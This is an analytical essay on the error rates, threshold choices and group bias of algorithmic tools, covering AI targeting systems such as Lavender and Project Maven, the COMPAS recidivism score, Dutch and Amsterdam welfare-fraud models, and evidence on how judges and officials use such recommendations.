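The simplest measure of a tool is accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. It is a poor guide when the base rate is low. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if under 5 per cent of arrested people reoffend, a model that always predicts no reoffending is right more than 95 per cent of the time. In the invented area with 30,000 fighters, a system that flagged nobody would classify 94.5 per cent of the adults correctly.

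Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the share of true cases caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested scored higher than a randomly chosen person who was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of sentencing tools, found 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. At 0.70, a tool ranks seven out of ten such pairs correctly, which is useful to a judge who would otherwise have little to go on but still leaves many mistakes.

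An AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the precision at the threshold an agency uses. As a rough calculation, suppose a targeting system matched the best pretrial result for the court tools, an AUC of 0.73, and the scores of fighters and civilians each followed a bell curve of the same width. With the threshold set to flag 0.58 per cent of civilians, the system would flag about 5 per cent of fighters. In the invented area, it would list roughly 1,500 fighters and 3,000 civilians. To flag 90 per cent of fighters at the same false positive rate, it would need an AUC above 0.99.

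A targeting system might still reach such a level. Court tools forecast conduct from a few facts about a defendant, whereas an army may hold years of intercepted calls and is asking about a man's present status. But producing a long list with few errors would require a system that separates people far better than any of these court tools, so anyone who reports such a list should have correspondingly strong evidence.

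### Lavender's ten per cent

+972 Magazine obtained footage of a lecture that the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave before the war. According to the magazine, he said that his unit ranked the software's results and set the threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

The magazine's sources said that Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. The army gave sweeping approval to use its lists after intelligence staff did the manual check that produced the 10 per cent figure. The sources said the staff checked a random sample of names, which is a reasonable way to estimate precision. If they checked 300 names, chance alone would leave the true precision between about 87 and 93 per cent. The check could not show how many militants Lavender had missed, because it covered only people the system had selected.

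The article is also inconsistent about what the staff counted as correct. It first says that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas" and later says that the other 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. If the staff used the first, broader category, fewer than 90 per cent of the selected people may have been fighters.

The army also changed the threshold. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that commanders constantly demanded more targets and that on a day without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". The number of marked people peaked at 37,000, and B. said that it depended on "where you set the bar". At lower thresholds, the system began to mark civil defence workers and police officers. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, but the two figures may come from different thresholds. If the army measured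 the error rate at a stricter threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names, more than 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

Under the cost rule, a commander can have good reason to move a threshold. A missed fighter may be more dangerous during a ground assault than in a lull, which raises C_FN and lowers the required probability. A shortage of targets does not justify lowering it, because the shortage does not make a given man more likely to be a militant or his wrongful death less serious. Civilian agencies also let workload set the threshold when they start at the top of a list and investigate as many people as their staff can handle. But this limits how many people a welfare office investigates, whereas B. describes a list being lengthened because there was spare capacity to strike.

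The IDF disputes the basis of this account, saying in a statement quoted by Opinio Juris that Lavender's database "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". If analysts did examine each name independently, as army rules require, the 10 per cent error rate applies to leads for them to investigate, and the rate among people attacked could be much lower. The magazine's sources gave no error rate for the slower manual process that Lavender reportedly replaced, so the public cannot tell whether the software made more mistakes than officers did without it.

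### Maven's detections

Unlike Lavender, Project Maven's computer vision identifies objects such as vehicles, people and buildings in images, and it errs by misidentifying objects or missing them. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, it was about 60 per cent correct, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In May 2024, Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that runs much of Maven, said its models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Nadibaidze and colleagues report this as a claim and cite no test results for it. The Pentagon figures and Whitworth's statement could both be true if they refer to different models or objects.

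Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, says Maven's first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate a week into its combat trials. A Lawfare review of *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the programme, says that more than half of the system's detections in early use were wrong. Both can be true of the same software because they measure different things. Suppose it examines 1,000 patches of ground, 100 of which contain a vehicle, and correctly classifies 80 per cent of the patches with vehicles and 80 per cent of those without. It finds 80 vehicles and raises 180 false alarms. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, but its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 31 per cent (80 of 260).

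*Point, click, destroy*, another account of Manson's book, gives the most recent figure. Long after the Americans began using Maven in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false alarms. The figure indicates how much work is left for the people checking the results, but calculating precision would also require the number of correct detections.

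Many false alarms can be acceptable at this stage. Lawfare describes a live American raid in which Maven detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. If an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds and a missed gunman may kill a soldier, weighing the two errors supports a very low threshold. This works only if the analyst rejects the false alarms. Once officers treat a detection as sufficient grounds for an attack, a false positive leads to a wrongful strike, and the same threshold is far too low. The reported change in Lavender's role is important for the same reason. Finding 90 per cent accuracy in a sample does not make a threshold suited to an auxiliary tool suitable for a strike list.

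### How errors build up through the stages of targeting

The chance that a strike hits a lawful target depends only partly on the precision of the list. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the process into stages, each of which can add errors.

The process starts with legal qualification, the decision that a class of people or objects, such as active members of an armed group, may lawfully be attacked. Wolf found no sign that armies use AI for this decision. If lawyers or commanders define the class too broadly, software that identifies its members without error will still select civilians.

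The next step, classification, sorts individual people or objects into targets and non-targets. The army has to choose a method, such as soldiers' own observation or software with human review, and the features that the method will use. Occasionally a feature is itself the legal reason for an attack, as when a camera shows someone carrying ammunition for an armed group, but more often it is a proxy. Even a uniform is a proxy, though usually a very good one, for membership of the enemy's forces, which is what makes soldiers lawful targets. Where fighters wear no uniform, the software has to combine many weak proxies. In a hypothetical example from Wolf with ten features, a person who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of being a target, and a person who shows nine might have an 80 or 75 per cent probability, depending on which feature is missing.

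Requiring the full set of features reduces wrongful flags but misses some fighters. In another of Wolf's illustrations, 99 per cent of the people who match a profile completely are targets, but only half of all targets match it completely. Accepting a 90 per cent match would find more fighters but also flag more civilians. Wolf calls the 1 per cent of complete matches who are not targets the rate of false positives. This is the share of flagged people who are civilians (100 per cent minus the precision), whereas the false positive rate in the formula above is the share of civilians who are flagged.

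In the last stage, identification and location, the army finds the person it has classified. Soldiers who meet an enemy in uniform can classify him on sight and do not need his name. When software produces a list of names first, someone must later confirm that the man in a particular house is the man on the list. Wolf points out that this creates two chances for error where conventional targeting usually has one. Identification can fail even for a large building, as it did in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

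B.'s account suggests that this stage caused many of the mistakes in Gaza. He said most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family. It is unclear whether the reported 10 per cent includes these cases. If the staff checked only whether each named person was affiliated with Hamas, it does not. The magazine also reported that the intended target was sometimes not in the house when the bomb fell.

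Small errors at each stage add up. Suppose a system lists 1,000 people as members of an armed group and 900 of them really are. Of those 900, 5 per cent have civilian jobs and the army should not have classed them as targets, which leaves 855. The tracking software then leads the army to the right person 90 per cent of the time, so about 770 of the 1,000 strikes would be aimed at a lawful target. The other 230 would not, although no stage was wrong more than a tenth of the time. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

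Human review can remove some false positives. Wolf calls the share that a reviewer catches the detection rate, and expects it to be higher when the reviewer applies a feature the software has not already used. Reviewers reportedly checked whether Lavender's targets were male, which could catch a woman flagged by mistake but not a man flagged by mistake.

Precision also counts targets, not deaths. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. The school was inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Whatever part AI played in choosing the target,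 a precision calculation would count this strike as one error.

### Measuring the errors

Wolf argues that an army's first precaution should be to establish how often its system is wrong, because its other duties depend on the answer. The law requires an army to do everything "feasible" to verify targets, which Wolf reads as allowing it to weigh civilian lives saved against military disadvantages such as delay. An army cannot make that comparison without knowing how many of the people flagged are civilians. If two in ten are, a measure that halves the errors spares one civilian for every ten people flagged, but if only one in a hundred is, the same measure spares one for every two hundred.

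A court can find out much of this from its own records. It can group the defendants it released last year by score, count the rearrests in each group and compare them with the forecasts. If a supposedly high-risk group has few rearrests, the court can raise the threshold and repeat the check the next year. Such records leave out jailed defendants and undetected crimes, but researchers have still compared several tools across many places and tested whether [errors fall more heavily on one group](#).

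An army seldom has comparable data on outcomes. It can check a random sample of names against independent intelligence before any attack, as Israeli staff reportedly did, but the result holds only for the threshold, the population and the definition of a fighter in use at the time. If any of these changes, the army needs a new sample, and +972 Magazine's sources mentioned none for the lower thresholds. After a strike, the army often can't reach the site, and its own investigators decide whether a dead man was a civilian.

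A 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha shows how an error can go uncounted. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The detection itself was correct, because there was a vehicle. The military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review, so its public record of the strike contains no error.

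Outsiders have even less information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Most of that rise reflects the larger number of strikes, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate would have killed about 60 civilians. But the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously had to meet a standard of near certainty, so the threshold that commanders applied may have changed at about the same time as the software. Airwars cannot separate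 the two effects, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

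## When errors fall more heavily on one group

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A targeting system with 90 per cent precision might make almost all its mistakes in one town, or about one kind of man. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in criminal justice, where it led to a public argument over COMPAS.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 investigative journalists at ProPublica tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where the courts used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records and looked for new arrests within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The journalists treated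 a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share scored medium or high among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored low among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
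| Precision: share with a new arrest among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score. Counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending widens the gap in false positives to about three to one.

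Northpointe replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge had no reason to discount such a score for either race. Other researchers also found that black and white defendants had similar rearrest rates at each score.

Both sides had their figures right. ProPublica asked how many of the people with no new arrest had been flagged by COMPAS, which matters to a defendant who is not going to reoffend. Northpointe asked how many of the people COMPAS had flagged had a new arrest, which a judge needs to know when reading a score.

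A later check, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that the journalists had included too many reoffenders in their two-year data set. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the precision. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the two measures conflict

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict was unavoidable. Her equation is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for precision, which statisticians call positive predictive value or PPV. As before, b is the base rate. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the system misses:

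FPR = [b/(1 − b)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

If a system has the same precision and the same false negative rate for two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly. This is because the false positive rate then differs between the groups only through b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate.

In Broward County, the difference in base rates would by itself have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap, and its slightly higher precision for black defendants narrowed it a little. Together, these differences produced the ratio of 1.9 that ProPublica found.

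The same arithmetic applies to targeting. Suppose an army searches two districts, each with 100,000 adults. Fighters make up 10 per cent of the adults in the first district and 2 per cent in the second. In both, the army's software has a precision of 90 per cent and misses 10 per cent of the fighters. In the first district, it flags 9,000 fighters and 1,000 of the 90,000 civilians, a false positive rate of 1.1 per cent. In the second, it flags 1,800 fighters and 200 of the 98,000 civilians, a rate of 0.2 per cent. A civilian in the first district is about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged, yet an officer who checked samples from the two lists would find them equally reliable.

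A court can close such a gap only by giving up something else. If it kept precision equal and brought the false positive rate for black defendants down to the white rate, it would miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. It could instead accept unequal precision by setting a higher threshold for black defendants. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice, because even a small difference in precision allows the error rates to come much closer together. But a black and a white defendant with the same score might then be treated differently, which many people would also call unfair.

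How much the gap matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If every medium or high score added a year in jail, then among defendants who were not going to be rearrested, black defendants would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants.

These calculations assume that arrest records show who reoffended. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police clear only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes, so some of the people counted as false positives probably did reoffend. If police catch a larger share of black offenders than of white ones, the true base rates are closer than the recorded ones. White defendants would then be more likely to reoffend than black defendants with the same score, so Northpointe's defence would fail.

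The defence also fails for women. ProPublica found that, among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5 per cent of women and 61.2 per cent of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, the law professor Huq (2019) doubts that any of these statistical measures identifies what is wrong with a racially unequal system. He would judge a tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority over time, including the effects on the children of people who go to jail. This is harder to calculate than a false positive rate, but it measures how much harm a tool does instead of just how evenly its errors are spread.

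### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

COMPAS does not use race as an input. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that race can still affect the results through other facts, such as age, since black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger. Chouldechova found that age, sex, criminal history and the current charge explained part of the gap in false positives, but a large difference remained.

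Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authorities used nationality directly as a risk factor in the "risk classification model" they adopted in 2013 to find inaccurate claims for childcare benefits. Applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores, although the benefit was open to parents of any nationality who lived in the country legally and worked or studied.

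When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended its payments and a civil servant reviewed the file. The civil servant could not see which facts had produced the score, so could not tell whether the suspicion was based on inconsistent paperwork or partly on nationality. Officials asked parents for further evidence but often refused to say what was missing. An error as small as a missing signature could lead them to demand back everything the family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

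The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of what went wrong. The repayment rules were harsh for everyone, and the tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases. A model with equal error rates would not have changed the rules or this incentive, but the use of nationality helped determine which families faced those rules.

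### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

An obvious remedy is to remove nationality from the model and test the results for bias. Amsterdam did both with Smart Check, a model its staff began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the staff trained it on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefit claims. They left out gender, nationality and age, tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

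The first tests still showed a bias against migrants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
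| Precision | 60% | 67% |

The pattern resembles the one in Broward County. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their files were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in theirs, but a flag was slightly more likely to be correct for a non-Dutch applicant. Someone who looked only at precision would conclude that the model was biased against the Dutch.

The city had to choose which measure to equalise. It chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In the training data, its data scientists gave more weight to Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less weight to the other cases. This almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but it widened the gap in precision and made the model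 less fair to parents, whom it was already more likely to flag wrongly.

In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding files that needed investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The city ended the pilot that November.

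Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training files had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would have fixed the excess, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may account for some of the change, because there were so few applications. Still, the model passed a bias test on one set of applicants and failed it on the next, although both sets came from the same city. An army that tests its software before a war and then uses it on a displaced population should expect a larger change in bias.

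### What fairness between groups means in targeting

The demand that a score treat all groups equally does not transfer directly to the two sides in a war. A court owes every defendant the same treatment, but an army is looking for members of one side. Because it does not search its own population for enemy fighters in the same way, its own civilians may face almost no risk of being wrongly flagged. That difference is not in itself evidence of bias, because international humanitarian law expects each side to attack the other's fighters. The Dutch research institute HCSS warns more generally in a 2025 policy note that terms such as "bias mitigation" may not match the standards of that law.

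Civilians on both sides are still entitled to protection from attack. One test of whether an army takes this seriously is whether it would use the same threshold if its own citizens, such as hostages, were among the people it was scoring.

The finding that does transfer is that, within the population under attack, civilians who live among fighters or resemble them in the data bear most of the errors. The two districts show that this can happen even when the software is equally precise everywhere and nobody involved is prejudiced. The civil defence workers whom Lavender reportedly flagged may be an example.

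Poorly chosen proxies make the problem worse. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) defines bias in military AI as an unintended leaning towards or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* gives the example of software that learned to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy and so mistakes hunters or wedding guests for fighters. Prepaid phones could be another misleading proxy because, as Bruun and Bo (2025) point out in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, migrant workers often use them. Software might also classify a deaf person's failure to respond as hostile.

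Sex and age are harder cases because they do help identify fighters. Suppose all 10,000 fighters in the first district are men aged 18 to 40, and another 20,000 men of that age are civilians. If all 1,000 of the software's mistakes are among these civilian men, their false positive rate is 5 per cent, while the rate for the other 70,000 civilians is zero. Making the software ignore sex and age would probably move some of the errors to women and older men without making the list more accurate.

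The greater danger is that officers treat being a man of military age as sufficient evidence that someone is a combatant, even though two-thirds of such men in this district are civilians. The United States made the same assumption in its practice of counting military-age men killed in strikes as combatants. SIPRI notes that the law does not expressly forbid using identity markers to recognise combatants, but considers crude stereotypes unlikely to be enough on their own.

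Bode and Bhila (2024) describe how such assumptions enter a system in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*. The training data may contain existing prejudices, such as the idea that a devout Muslim is an extremist. Technical choices can add others, because software tends to recognise people less well if its training data contains few people like them. Officers can introduce more when they use the system, and uncorrected results may become data for later decisions. Project Maven's developers first built it for the campaign against the Islamic State, so they had particular groups in mind.

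These are reasons to expect bias, but they do not show how large it is. Bode and Bhila give no error rates by group for any military system. SIPRI drew partly on hypothetical cases that it discussed with 15 experts at a workshop in February 2025. The civilian evidence on the size of bias is much stronger because ProPublica and Amsterdam could count the errors.

Targeting software can also harm people whom it never scores. Armies may use it to estimate how many civilians are near a target, and it can miss some of them. SIPRI gives the example of software that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its training data included no images of them. Pre-war data may be particularly misleading, since the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to 30 per cent during a conflict. An officer who relies on an estimate that is too low may approve a strike that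 they would have judged unacceptable with a correct count. COMPAS has no direct equivalent of this problem, because its errors concern the defendant being scored.

More representative data would reduce some of these errors, but Bruun and Bo point out that collecting it may require more surveillance of the local population.

Equal false positive rates would also be a strange goal for an army, because it could reach them by wrongly flagging about 890 more civilians in the second district, which would make nobody in the first any safer. Or it could use a stricter threshold in the first district, which would reduce the number of civilians wrongly flagged there from 1,000 to about 180 but let more fighters escape. Only the stricter threshold protects civilians, so Huq's concern with the size of the burden is more useful for targeting than a rule that errors must be evenly spread.

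### The ban on adverse distinction

International humanitarian law bans "adverse distinction", which means that a party to a conflict may not treat people worse because of their race, religion, sex, political opinion or a similar characteristic. An army would break this rule by withholding food from prisoners because of their sexual orientation. Uniform treatment can also break it, for example if an army serves every prisoner the same meals regardless of religious dietary rules.

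Bode and Bhila say this ban clearly prohibits the practices behind algorithmic bias, whether or not anyone intended them. SIPRI says the ban certainly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners, but it is unsettled whether the ban also applies to attacks. Some states and legal experts think it does. SIPRI's reading is safer because Bode and Bhila do not discuss the difference between holding prisoners and choosing targets.

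If the ban does cover targeting, whether unequal treatment breaches it would depend largely on the reason for that treatment. Under the test SIPRI takes from human rights law, a distinction is arbitrary if it disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or sex, compared with others in a similar situation, and has no objective and reasonable justification. An army could defend the higher false positive rate in the first district by pointing to the larger number of fighters there, but it would struggle to defend flagging people for being devout if it had never checked whether devoutness helped to identify fighters.

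Armies have to address known biases even if the ban on discrimination does not apply, because they must still distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions before attacking. SIPRI argues that an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors falls outside an army's lawful discretion. Negligence may be enough to violate the duty to take precautions. A commander who learns that a model misclassifies displaced people as militants because both change phones often would therefore have to respond, whether or not the error legally counts as discrimination.

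### Bias in human targeting

Officers who choose targets without software are biased too. Bruun and Bo accept that unconscious assumptions led armed forces to make disastrous decisions long before AI, and SIPRI says crude proxies did too. In the American "signature strikes", for instance, officers attacked unidentified people because their behaviour seemed to fit that of militants. Reaching Critical Will's *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI* warns that programmers could write the cultural assumptions behind those strikes into software.

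Amsterdam offers a rare direct comparison because the city tested its caseworkers as well as Smart Check. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals. When the city abandoned the model, it returned to a process it knew was biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials.

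Unequal errors alone are not a good reason to reject software, but that does not show that the software is better. Amsterdam could compare its software with human judgment because it had applicants' demographic details and investigators who could recheck the files. No comparable public test has compared military officers with targeting software, so it is unproven whether software would reduce or increase bias in targeting.

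Bruun and Bo argue that software's speed, scale and opacity can amplify a bias, which is a reason to worry more about software than about human judgment. An officer who distrusts men with prepaid phones affects only the cases that officer handles, and a colleague may disagree, but a model built on the same assumption applies it to everyone it scores. Developers can correct the error everywhere at once, which is an advantage of software, but they have to look for it first.

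An army that wants to compare the software with unaided human judgement should test its officers before it introduces the software. Bode and Bhila cite research suggesting that people can adopt a system's bias and keep it after they stop using the system. Officers tested later might repeat the software's mistakes, which would make the software look no worse than human judgement.

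## What people do with a machine's recommendation

Agencies and armies rely on human reviewers to catch their software's mistakes. Critics often reply that reviewers rubber-stamp its recommendations. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. They accept bad advice, and when they overrule the software they often make the decision worse. Green argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. He wanted agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the task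 and that the planned oversight works.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is enough, because the bias also depends on how developers design the system and how the organisation using it runs the work.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when the advice is right. A reviewer can avoid both errors only by telling good advice from bad, and the rate at which reviewers agree with the software does not measure this ability. A reviewer who agrees with 95 per cent of recommendations may be careless, or may have checked each one and found that 95 per cent were right. A reviewer who rejects a third of them may be rejecting correct ones. The useful test is whether people make fewer mistakes with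 the software than without it.

### Judges in Dane County

Researchers ran that test in Dane County, Wisconsin, in what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court. A formula turned scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment into a single recommendation, either cash bail, which a defendant must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

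Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. The judges' decisions matched the tool's almost as often when they had not seen its advice, so that figure overstates how much they deferred to it. The table is calculated from case counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
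| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the tool's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge gave a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw its recommendation (standard error 2.0). On net, seeing the recommendation changed the decision in fewer than one in five of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with the tool. Judges still rejected almost half of its recommendations for cash bail.

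The researchers wanted to know whether the advice reduced errors, but nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is called the selective labels problem, and randomisation gets around it. Suppose a court divides 2,000 defendants at random into two groups of 1,000, so that roughly the same number in each group, K, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. K is unknown, but the court can count the defendants who were given a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. Say there are 600 in the group without the tool and 620 in the group with it. The judge then wrongly imposed bail on K − 600 people in the first group and K − 620 in the second, so the tool prevented 20 such errors, whatever K is. The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told defendants their scores and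 this changed how the defendants behaved.

The recommendation did not significantly change the share of decisions that judges got wrong, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The result was similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

One reason is that the advice changed few decisions, so it had little chance to prevent errors. Another is that the advice was worse than the judges' own judgement. A court that followed the tool automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it, so judges who followed the advice more often would probably have made more mistakes.

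The trial is limited to one county and one fairly simple tool, and the published analysis uses interim data. A small average effect can also hide larger effects in opposite directions. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the scores made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. Judges who see scores in half of their cases may also begin to think differently about the other half, which would hide part of the tool's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the county's data to simulate how judges' own biases could change the effect that such a trial measures.

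Less rigorous studies also point to small effects. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm's own. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

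### When overruling the tool helps

Judges in Virginia also often overruled their tool, which the state introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that the recommendations lost influence over time. One would expect the opposite if judges were gradually handing their decisions to the software.

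Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the recommendations for diversion instead of overriding some of them, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but there would have been slightly more reoffending. The estimate is tentative because they had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

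A judge may have good reason to depart from the tool's advice. Sentencing also involves punishment and mercy, so a judge may accept that a young offender is high-risk but still think a long sentence unjust. But such reasons do not explain everything that Stevenson and Doleac found. When the offender was black, judges tended to depart from the advice toward longer sentences. Human review can therefore add bias as well as remove it.

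In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied which judges overrule a bail algorithm well. They used data from a court that assigned cases to its 62 judges at random. A minority of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. In a 2023 version of the study, about nine in ten did worse.

To learn how the better judges made decisions, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless. They then trained a model to predict each group's decisions. Adding these facts improved the model's predictions for the better judges but worsened them for the others, which suggests that the better judges were using such facts consistently. The better judges were less likely to release people who were accused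 of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which the algorithm also lacked but which does little to predict whether someone will cause trouble before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as suggestive evidence because there were so few judges.

A reviewer may also accept advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022). They found no automation bias, since participants were no more willing to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. But in the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed.

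The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, and the effect of stereotypes did not appear. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their evidence of selective acceptance therefore comes from the public, and it is unclear whether officials behave the same way in ordinary times. If they do, review will be weakest where the reviewer shares the software's bias. An officer who already assumes that young men in a certain district are fighters is unlikely to question a system that flags them.

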